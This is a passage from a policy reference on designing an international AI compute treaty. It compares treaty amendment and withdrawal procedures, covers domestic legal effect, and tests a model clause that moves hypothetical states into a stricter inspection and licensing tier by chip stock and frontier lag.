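State A's stock would grow 16% by day 45 and about a third by day 90. These deadlines are tight but have precedents. The Commission designated ByteDance 64 days after the company's notification, and gave it about a week to answer the preliminary views. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed at most 24 days to resolve a dispute over inspectors' access to a site.

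Three experts drawn by lot from a standing list would hear each case, excluding nationals of the state concerned and of any state that had asked for the review. They would rule on time even if the state concerned did not appear.

The burden of proof should depend on the complaint. If a state disputes the arithmetic, the calculating office must be able to reproduce its total from the published inputs. If a state disputes the data, the secretariat has to defend its figure under the same error rule it used to classify the state, but the figure stands if the state keeps inspectors out. A state that says the indicator misrepresents it should have to prove that this is more likely than not. The EU's "high degree of plausibility" may sound like a stricter standard, but the EU uses it to decide who gets a full investigation. Under the treaty, every admissible complaint would get a full investigation,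 and a weak one would gain the state very little because its duties would stay in force in the meantime.

The treaty should also list the grounds for that last type of complaint. A state could argue that foreign organisations control the chips, that the hardware can't work together on a large training run, or that the secretariat assigned another state's model to it. The state could not cite its peaceful intentions or the cost of compliance. A successful argument should lift only the duties it concerns, so State B could be excused from licensing its tenants' work but would still have to admit inspectors.

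As under the AI Act, a state that wins its challenge should have to report any change in the facts. If B's tenants left and local firms took over the chips, B would lose its exemption. A state that loses should have to wait six months and bring new evidence before it can challenge on the same ground again.

Other parties also need a right to complain, since State C would be unlikely to object to a tier that was too light. They would face the same deadlines and have to give the panel enough evidence to justify an inspection or a new model test. Any party that thought the panel had misread the treaty could then go to arbitration, but the duties would stay in force in the meantime. The arbitrators could correct the interpretation for future cases and send the classification back to the panel, but they should not recount the chips themselves.

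## Changing a state's obligations without a new act of consent

A government may object that it never agreed to the heavier duties, and an appeals panel that corrects wrong figures can't resolve that objection. Treaties bind only the states that consent to them. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. States usually consent by ratifying the treaty, after getting whatever approval their constitutions require.

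### What a state accepts when it ratifies

The simplest defence of automatic graduation is that the state consented in advance. State A's parliament could read the whole treaty before ratifying it, including the threshold of one million H100-equivalents and the duties of the upper tier. When A's chip stock crosses the threshold, its duties change under the text it already ratified.

A government may give that consent without much thought if the upper tier looks remote. At its current rate of growth, State A will cross the threshold 32 months after it had only 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the threshold. Such consent would still be valid, but the secretariat could make it better informed by giving every joining state a forecast of when it might graduate.

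It is harder to claim that a state consented in advance when the parties change the threshold later. If a majority lowers it to 500,000, State A has agreed to the voting procedure but not to the new number, which it may have voted against. Limits written into the treaty help because a state that ratifies a formula with fixed limits, such as the one for the training line, knows the worst case, which it would not know under an unlimited power of revision. Conversion factors need limits too, since a change of number format alone raised State A's stock by half.

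The claim is weakest for new obligations. Suppose the parties add a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP to the upper tier. State A agreed to license such runs and admit inspectors, which is very different from stopping them. If accepting the amendment procedure counted as consent to the ban, a state that ratified the treaty would have agreed to almost anything.

Legal scholars disagree about how far modern treaties have moved away from consent. Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that the flexible procedures in environmental treaties do not depart significantly from it. Krisch (2013) sees a more limited role for consent, partly offset by representation and consultation. Besson defends its central role in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), arguing that democratic states reasonably disagree. Tier thresholds are a good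 example of where such disagreement arises, because governments differ over how dangerous a million chips are.

### Four procedures for later changes

Conferences of the parties spread after 1972 as a way to manage environmental treaties more efficiently and flexibly, according to Fitzmaurice (2023). Some treaties let these meetings, or similar bodies, change obligations without requiring every state to ratify again.

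The Montreal Protocol gives its parties the most power to change obligations without new consent. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties can "adjust" the controls on chemicals the protocol already covers, as well as the factors that convert each chemical into a common measure of ozone damage. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries with lighter controls and a majority of the other parties. An adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, and later adjustments cut it to zero from 1996. The parties can add a new chemical only by amendment, which requires ratification.

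The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets safety rules for ships, uses tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2004), applies this to amendments to most of the technical annex. An amendment is accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the governments choose one, unless more than a third of governments object or the objectors control half of the world's merchant tonnage. If the amendment passes, a state that objected is not bound by it, but other countries no longer have to recognise that state's ship certificates on the matter. A government that needs more time can exempt itself for a year without losing that recognition.

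The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals gives states more ways to avoid new obligations. An addition to its lists binds a state one year after the official notice unless the state refuses in time. A state can also declare on joining that it will be bound only by additions it ratifies. The University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* names 20 countries that did so, including China, India, Russia, Canada and South Korea. The University of Oregon also records that Estonia later withdrew its declaration.

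Three additions adopted in May 2023 took effect in February 2025, according to the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025). Britain refused all three, Singapore and Thailand refused two each, and the European Union, Norway and Ethiopia refused one each. The official notice went out nine months after the vote, so even the states that accepted the additions were not bound until 21 months after it.

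The same option would badly weaken an AI threshold. If the parties lowered the threshold from 1,000,000 to 500,000 and State A refused, A would stay in its old tier seven months longer, and other states near the threshold would have the same reason to refuse.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* separates technical changes from amendments. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties with none against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. A technical change to the annexes needs only a recommendation from the Executive Council, provided no party objects within 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all the parties. An approved change normally binds all parties 180 days after notification. The convention excludes some parts of the annexes from this procedure, including definitions that concern only challenge inspections.

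The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to the list of chemicals in October 2018, according to a decision published by the Government of Canada. The conference adopted it together with a Russian proposal in November 2019. China Daily reported that the head of the treaty's organisation said this was the list's first update. The changes took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal, and State A's stock would grow sevenfold in that time.

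The table shows the shortest time each procedure normally takes, leaving out any scientific review beforehand.

| Procedure | Can one state stay outside the change? | Shortest usual time from proposal to effect | State A's growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | No | About 12 months | 3.3-fold |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Yes, but it loses recognition of its certificates | About 24 months | 11-fold |
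| Stockholm addition | Yes | About 18 months | 6-fold |
| Chemical Weapons Convention technical change | No | About 12 months | 3.3-fold |

For an AI treaty, the Montreal procedure suits threshold changes best, because a state near the threshold can't exempt itself. The treaty would need shorter notice periods and limits on how far a vote can move the threshold. New duties should require ratification. If ratification proved too slow, the parties could use tacit acceptance with a penalty like the one in SOLAS, so that a state that refused a duty would lose the related benefits.

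### The revision articles in MIRI's drafts

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives very few actors the power to revise. The head of its technical body can change a training threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto on the Council.

The Council can also amend the main text by consensus. Its amendments take effect without a vote by the other parties, which can only make recommendations. By ratifying, Brazil would therefore agree in advance to obligations that two other governments might write later. Scher and colleagues want revisions to require only a few parties so that the agreement stays responsive and flexible. They also argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken its limits, but the same rule would let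 either government block a lasting change that tightens them.

An alternative version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* protects smaller states much better. Under its Article XIV, all parties must accept amendments to the main text, but a majority of the Executive Council can change definitions and methods of implementation. A proposal the Council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days, so silence would count as acceptance. Any single state could then block an amendment, including State A if the amendment would add duties to the upper tier.

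A tier treaty could adopt the 30-day emergency power for threshold changes, since State A's stock grows only about 10% in a month. The power should stay within the limits that states ratified and should not extend to new duties.

### The US Senate and *NRDC v. EPA*

A change can bind a state internationally and still have no force in its courts. American lawyers call a treaty self-executing if courts can apply it without a further statute. A reclassification could be self-executing in a different sense, moving a state into the upper tier automatically while its government still lacked the legal power to license training runs.

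A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. With roughly 72% of the world's AI compute, the United States would start in the model treaty's upper tier, so automatic graduation would hardly affect it. Senators would probably worry more about later votes that added duties to the tier or lowered the size at which American companies needed a training licence.

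The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered such later votes in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to end most use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries by 2005. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, with 7,659 tonnes from new production and the rest from existing stocks. The agency authorised all 7,659 tonnes of new production. The Council, an environmental group, argued that the parties' decisions required the agency to subtract more of the existing stocks from that figure.

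The court ruled that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Otherwise, it reasoned, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The judges avoided ruling on whether the Constitution permits this by treating the decisions as political commitments. They compared the case to a hypothetical treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed on a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit, and said nobody would think that agreement had changed American law.

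Much of the early commentary focused on the constitutional argument, according to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). But Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". On the exemption, the protocol's text contained only an agreement to reach another agreement, so the decisions had no conditions to interpret.

An AI treaty could avoid that weakness by putting the trigger and the duties in the text the Senate approves. The secretariat would then only establish whether a state had crossed the threshold. Later changes to the threshold are less secure, but Congress could provide for them in advance. When it wrote the Clean Air Act, it defined the protocol to include formal "adjustments", though both sides agreed that the decisions in this case were not adjustments. An AI licensing law could similarly cover later threshold changes within fixed limits. The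 D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the constitution allows this, so a company that needed a licence because of such a change might still challenge it.

Congress may also prefer not to give such open-ended approval. For methyl bromide, it told the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter. If the parties had later tightened the schedule, the change would have needed another act of Congress to take effect in American law.

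Edwards also left open whether American courts must follow the ruling of an international tribunal that the United States has agreed to obey. Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in domestic courts. An appeals panel's ruling would probably also need a statute to make it enforceable there.

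The Dutch constitution is much more open to international decisions. Its Article 92 allows a treaty to give legislative, executive and judicial powers to international institutions. Under Article 93, treaty provisions and those institutions' decisions bind everyone once published, provided their content is capable of doing so. Article 94 gives them priority over conflicting Dutch statutes. A Dutch court might therefore enforce a clear ban on training runs above a new threshold directly against a company. A duty to set up a licensing office would still need legislation, because a court can't create a regulator.

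Other countries accept later changes through the wording of their laws. Samoa's *Ozone Layer Protection Regulations 2006* define the parent ozone convention to include any amendments that "are, or will become binding on Samoa". A similar definition in AI laws would save parliaments from voting on every new threshold, though some constitutions might not permit it.

### Automatic or political reclassification

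Supporters of automatic graduation emphasise its speed, since State A could outgrow its tier before a committee could meet. A fixed rule also protects the decision from the kind of political bargaining that prolonged Turkey's dispute over the climate annexes. If other governments had to vote on A's tier, A could try to sway their votes by offering investment or threatening to cancel contracts.

The voting rule affects how easily that bargaining succeeds. Suppose 150 other parties vote on whether to reclassify State A. If reclassification needs a two-thirds majority, A can stop it by winning over 51 governments. If reclassification is automatic unless a two-thirds majority votes to stop it, A needs 100.

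Critics object that governments should answer for a decision as serious as sending inspectors into another country. A formula still applies after its indicator has stopped measuring anything useful, and it makes no allowance for a war or a financial crisis. Smaller states may have had little influence over the threshold. An automatic rule also repeats any systematic error in every case, while a committee might ask why ten states had crossed the threshold in one month.

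Scher and colleagues accept parts of both arguments. They want technical limits to change quickly because AI does. But they favour careful review of major revisions, since overzealous officials could otherwise impose misguided restrictions. The same approach suits tiers. The parties should openly decide where the line is and the consequences of crossing it, and the line should then apply without another vote. Governments would still be accountable for the rule, but State A could not negotiate over how it applies to State A.

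Some states may leave the treaty instead of accepting the upper tier. If graduation requires a vote, the other parties can offer concessions to try to keep a state in. But a state can then threaten to leave whenever it approaches the threshold, and each concession encourages the next state to do the same. Under an automatic rule, nobody can make a concession, so the threat is less useful, although a state might still carry it out.

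### An emergency brake

A brake would let the parties suspend reclassifications after an obvious failure. It would be most useful for mistakes that affect many states, such as a wrong conversion factor for a popular chip. If only one state's count is wrong, that state should use the appeals procedure.

The power to block a change should not depend on shares of computing power. According to UNEP, the original ozone rule required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the consumption of the controlled chemicals, but the parties later replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of the two groups of countries. If an AI treaty required half of the world's compute for every decision, the United States could block any of them. If it copied the SOLAS rule on tonnage instead, American objections alone could stop a change.

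A fixed number of objectors would make blocking easy in a large treaty. For most annexes of the 1998 regional protocol on long-lasting toxic chemicals, sixteen objections are enough to stop a change (UK Government, 2024). Parties that have neither accepted the fast procedure nor ratified the change also count towards the sixteen.

For a suspension, an AI treaty could require the votes of two-thirds of all parties, including majorities of both the upper-tier states and the rest, and exclude the state concerned from voting. The suspension should end after 90 days unless the parties vote again, and duties to report chips and keep usage logs should continue during it.

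### Reservations, withdrawal and benefits

A reservation is a statement by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty or changes how that part applies to it. If a treaty allowed reservations to the trigger, the states most likely to graduate would have the strongest reason to make them. The Montreal Protocol bans all reservations. An AI treaty could allow them on minor matters, such as the language of reports, but not on the trigger or the duties of any tier.

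Withdrawal is harder to control. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. With that notice period, State A could wait until it entered the upper tier to give notice and still leave at about the time the first inspections were due.

Even 12 months' notice might not be enough. If State A gave notice today, it would cross the threshold in a little over nine months and enter the upper tier two to three months later, at about the time its withdrawal took effect. With 24 months' notice, A would spend about a year in the upper tier, long enough for inspections and licensing to begin. It would have about 4.3 million H100-equivalents when it left, but other governments would know much more about how it used them.

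The Montreal Protocol is stricter: a party can give notice of withdrawal only after four years under the protocol's first controls, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. Such a long commitment could deter states from joining an AI treaty, especially if the parties could add duties in the meantime. A fair compromise would be 24 months' notice, with a shorter period for a state that leaves because the parties have imposed a duty it never ratified.

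The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and either give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If the state later tried to build superintelligence, other states could use force to stop it. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. Such conditions would be out of proportion in a treaty that only licenses and inspects, and a state determined to leave might ignore them. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

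Benefits that end on withdrawal would be easier to enforce. The parties could agree to stop selling chips or renting computing power to a state that leaves. If the host countries were all parties, State C would then lose up to 500,000 of the 650,000 H100-equivalents its firms use. State A would struggle to keep doubling its stock if it relied on imported chips. The threat would be much weaker against a state that makes its own chips, and exporters would lose the sales.

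The upper tier also needs benefits, because a state that stays in the treaty may still try to avoid graduating. Other parties could recognise an upper-tier state's training licences, so that its developers wouldn't have to repeat safety tests in every market. A fund could pay for new licensing offices in poorer states. The Montreal Protocol's fund covers the agreed extra costs of developing countries, although those countries are in that treaty's lighter tier.

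These benefits should not reward a state for building more chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. If the upper tier came with a seat on a governing council, a state with 900,000 H100-equivalents could spend about $3 billion on chips to qualify. Recognised licences and help with compliance carry less of this risk, since they mostly offset costs that come with the tier.

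## A model clause tested on three states

The parts of a graduation rule interact, so this section applies one complete clause to States A, B and C to show the combined effect in months and chips.

The clause below is an illustration written for this reference and does not appear in any treaty or published draft. It is deliberately simple, with the same grace period for every duty and no rule on missing reports or appeals, so that the test runs can show what problems those simplifications cause.

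> 1. The Secretariat shall certify the compute stock and frontier lag of each Party at the end of every third month, and shall publish both within one month.
> 2. A Party's compute stock is the total capacity, in H100-equivalents, of the AI chips operating in its territory.
> 3. A Party's frontier lag is the number of months since any model first matched the score of the Party's best model on the tests in the Annex. The lag is zero if no model has a higher score.
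> 4. A Party enters the upper tier when the Secretariat publishes a second consecutive reading of its compute stock above 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, or a second consecutive reading of its frontier lag below 6 months.
> 5. The duties of the upper tier bind the Party 6 months after that publication.
> 6. A Party leaves the upper tier when the Secretariat publishes a fourth consecutive reading that shows both a compute stock below 700,000 H100-equivalents and a frontier lag above 12 months.

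The Annex also has to define the unit. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a good definition based on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each input number. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. Nvidia's B200 scores 36,000 at both 16 bits (2,250 × 16) and 4 bits (9,000 × 4), so it counts as 2.3 H100s and State A's stock stays at about 400,000 whichever format the Secretariat uses.

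The exit line of 700,000 leaves room for readings that are wrong by up to about 18% in either direction.

### State A

State A's best model is nine months behind the frontier, so the state can enter the upper tier only through its compute stock, which doubles every seven months. The first run assumes every reading is exact.

| Month | Stock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | First reading |
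| 3 | 538,000 | Reading below the line |
| 6 | 725,000 | Reading below the line |
| 9 | 975,000 | Reading 2.5% below the line |
| 9.3 | 1,000,000 | A crosses the line |
| 12 | 1,310,000 | First reading above the line |
| 15 | 1,770,000 | Second reading confirms the crossing |
| 16 | 1,950,000 | Secretariat publishes, and A enters the upper tier |
| 22 | 3,530,000 | Duties bind A |

State A's duties take effect almost 13 months after it crosses the threshold. It waits nearly three months for the next reading, three more for the confirmation and one for publication. The grace period is the remaining six months.

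By then A has 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the world. If A's developers had used every chip for training since the crossing, they could have completed about 27 unlicensed runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Suppose paragraph 2 also counts capacity due to start operating within 12 months. If A's plans are accurate, the reading at month 0 is already 1.3 million. The reading at month 3 confirms it, the Secretariat publishes at month 4, and the duties bind A at month 10. By then A has 1.08 million H100-equivalents, about three weeks after crossing the line.

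Even if the Secretariat counted only half of the planned capacity, the first reading above the line would come at month 3 and the duties would bind at month 13, nine months sooner than in the first run. But the Secretariat would need to know what states are planning. When Federal Reserve staff charted planned AI clusters through 2030, they left China out because they had too little information on its projects.

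If licensing and inspections still had to wait for one certified reading of a million H100-equivalents in operation, State A's date would move from month 10 to month 13 with quarterly readings or month 11 with monthly ones.

Counting chips on delivery would be a smaller step in the same direction. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered, and notes that they may come online later. If installation took three months, counting from delivery would make each of A's dates three months earlier.

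### States B and C

The result for State B depends on paragraph 2. An alternative version of that paragraph would count the chips that a state's firms use, wherever the chips are. The result for State C depends on whether the clause includes the frontier lag. The table gives the month in which the duties bind, first if the stock never changes and then if it doubles every seven months, as A's does. The first four rows leave out the lag.

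| State and test | Stock at month 0 | Duties bind, constant stock | Duties bind, stock doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, chips in its territory | 1,200,000 | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| B, chips its firms use | 60,000 | Never | Month 40 |
| C, chips in its territory | 150,000 | Never | Month 31 |
| C, chips its firms use | 650,000 | Never | Month 16 |
| C, frontier lag of 3 months | Any | Month 10 | Month 10 |

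Neither version of paragraph 2 works well for B, and moving the threshold wouldn't help. The clause needs to use the first count for inspections and the second for licensing.

Data for a count by use exist for at least some large sites. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres has separate columns for owner and user, with SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

The exit rule also gives mixed results. Suppose B enters the tier by territory, and its foreign tenants remove their chips just before the month 12 reading. The readings at months 12, 15, 18 and 21 are all about 60,000, so B leaves the tier at month 22. Inspectors would have had little to inspect for those ten months, which is tolerable.

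State A would have a harder time leaving. Even if it sold all its chips, it would stay in the upper tier until its lag grew from nine months to more than 12. A entered because of its chips, but paragraph 6 would keep it there because of a model that was never close enough to the frontier to qualify it for the tier.

C's exit would be slow too. If its developers stopped improving their model at month 10, the lag would pass 12 months at month 19, and C would leave at month 31.

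### The choice of capability tests

State C enters the upper tier only because its lag is below six months, and the choice of tests in the Annex could easily change that. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the closed frontier on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the analysis has only about 110 data points, but the two ranges fall on different sides of the clause's six-month threshold.

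Other measurements of how far open-weight models lag vary just as much, from about three months in Raschka's comparison to six or seven on hacking ability in Barry's. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. These figures cover different models and dates, so some of the variation reflects real differences in lag. But a treaty that referred only to "frontier lag" would leave the Secretariat to decide which states belonged in the upper tier.

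States should not choose the tests either. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. A company looking for customers will emphasize those 12, but a government hoping to stay in a lighter tier would prefer to be tested on the others.

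A modest scoring error could keep C out. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, C's three-month lag would appear to be six months if the tests understated its model's score by 3.5 points. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini extends 3.7 points below the central estimate. Epoch's four-month gap for open-weight models corresponds to eight points, so the frontier has probably moved faster in 2026. At that rate, the error would have to be six points. A second reading gives little protection, because the same model will probably score about the same on the same tests.

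Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models since 2023 have trailed American models by seven months on average, with a range from four to 14. A state with that record would usually be outside the six-month line. But two readings within the line would put it in the stricter upper tier, and it would then need four readings with a lag above 12 months to leave. The clause would therefore keep such a state in the upper tier for long periods, which is defensible if the main worry is failing to include a capable state.

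### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table starts from State A and the original clause and changes one thing. The stock in the last column is always A's true stock.

| Change | First reading above the line | Second reading | Duties bind | Stock when duties bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 22 | 3.5 million |
| Stock doubles every 6 months | 9 | 12 | 19 | 3.6 million |
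| Stock doubles every 9 months | 12 | 15 | 22 | 2.2 million |
| Stock doubles every 14 months | 21 | 24 | 31 | 1.9 million |
| Readings 6% too high | 9 | 12 | 19 | 2.6 million |
| Readings 6% too low | 12 | 15 | 22 | 3.5 million |
| Readings miss a third of the chips | 15 | 18 | 25 | 4.8 million |
| No report at month 12, and the count restarts | 15 | 18 | 25 | 4.8 million |
| No report at month 12, and the Secretariat projects A's growth | 12 | 15 | 22 | 3.5 million |
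| 12-month appeal that stops the grace period | 12 | 15 | 34 | 11.6 million |
| 12-month appeal with duties in force | 12 | 15 | 22 | 3.5 million |
| Monthly readings | 10 | 11 | 18 | 2.4 million |

Faster growth brings the date forward but hardly changes the stock A has by then. Doubling every six months quadruples the stock each year, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power grew in 2024 and 2025. Doubling every nine months matches Epoch AI's October figure for new capacity worldwide. At that slower pace, A crosses the threshold just before month 12, and the reading is only 1,008,000. If it had been 1% lower, A would have had another three months.

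Because readings are quarterly, a small error can change when the duties begin in some months but not in others. The month 9 reading is just below the line, so an overcount of 2.6% would bring the duties forward by three months. The month 12 reading is so far above the line that an undercount would make no difference until it reached about 24%.

A reading that misses a third of the chips is an extreme but realistic case, since smuggled chips may make up about that share of China's stock. That estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but the plausible range is 10% to 80%. Because hidden stocks are so uncertain, the treaty body couldn't simply add a standard correction to every state's count.

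The missed report exposes the clause's worst gap. If a missing reading restarts the count, a state can avoid the upper tier's duties indefinitely by reporting only every other quarter, because it would never have two consecutive readings. Existing rules give little help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that European and American compute thresholds rely on figures that the regulated parties report themselves.

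Public tracking alone could not fill the gap. If the Secretariat could see only 44% of A's chips, the share of world AI compute that Epoch AI's explorer covers, the duties would bind A at month 28, when A had 6.4 million H100-equivalents. Projecting from A's past growth works much better, provided A reported honestly before it stopped reporting.

An appeal delays the duties more than anything else in the table. The 34-month figure applies if the grace period stops while the panel hears the case. If the grace period kept running and only the duties waited for the ruling, they would bind A at month 28. If the duties stayed in force during the appeal, the appeal would cause no delay.

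### Signs that a draft clause will fail

A drafter can check a proposed clause for these faults:

- It does not say whose chips count. State B's duties begin at month 10 under one version of paragraph 2 and never under the other.
- It does not fix the unit. Counting each chip in its fastest number format would start State A at 600,000 instead of 400,000, and the duties would bind it at month 16 without a single extra chip.
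- It relies on compute alone. State C then stays out of the upper tier for as long as its stock stays the same, although its best model is three months behind the frontier.
- It sets a frontier lag without naming the tests. Open-weight models are inside the six-month line on some published measurements and outside it on others.
- It asks for consecutive readings but has no rule for a missing one. Reporting every second quarter is enough to escape.
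- It takes readings too rarely for the growth it expects. Switching from quarterly to monthly readings brings State A's duties forward by four months.
- It ignores capacity under construction. Counting that capacity moves the date from month 22 to month 10.
- It gives every duty the same grace period. In State A's case, this accounts for six of the nearly 13 months between the crossing and the first new duty.
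- It lets an appeal stop the clock. A 12-month case then more than triples the stock State A has when the duties bind.
- It makes a state pass an exit test unrelated to the reason it entered. State A could sell all its chips and still have to admit inspectors.
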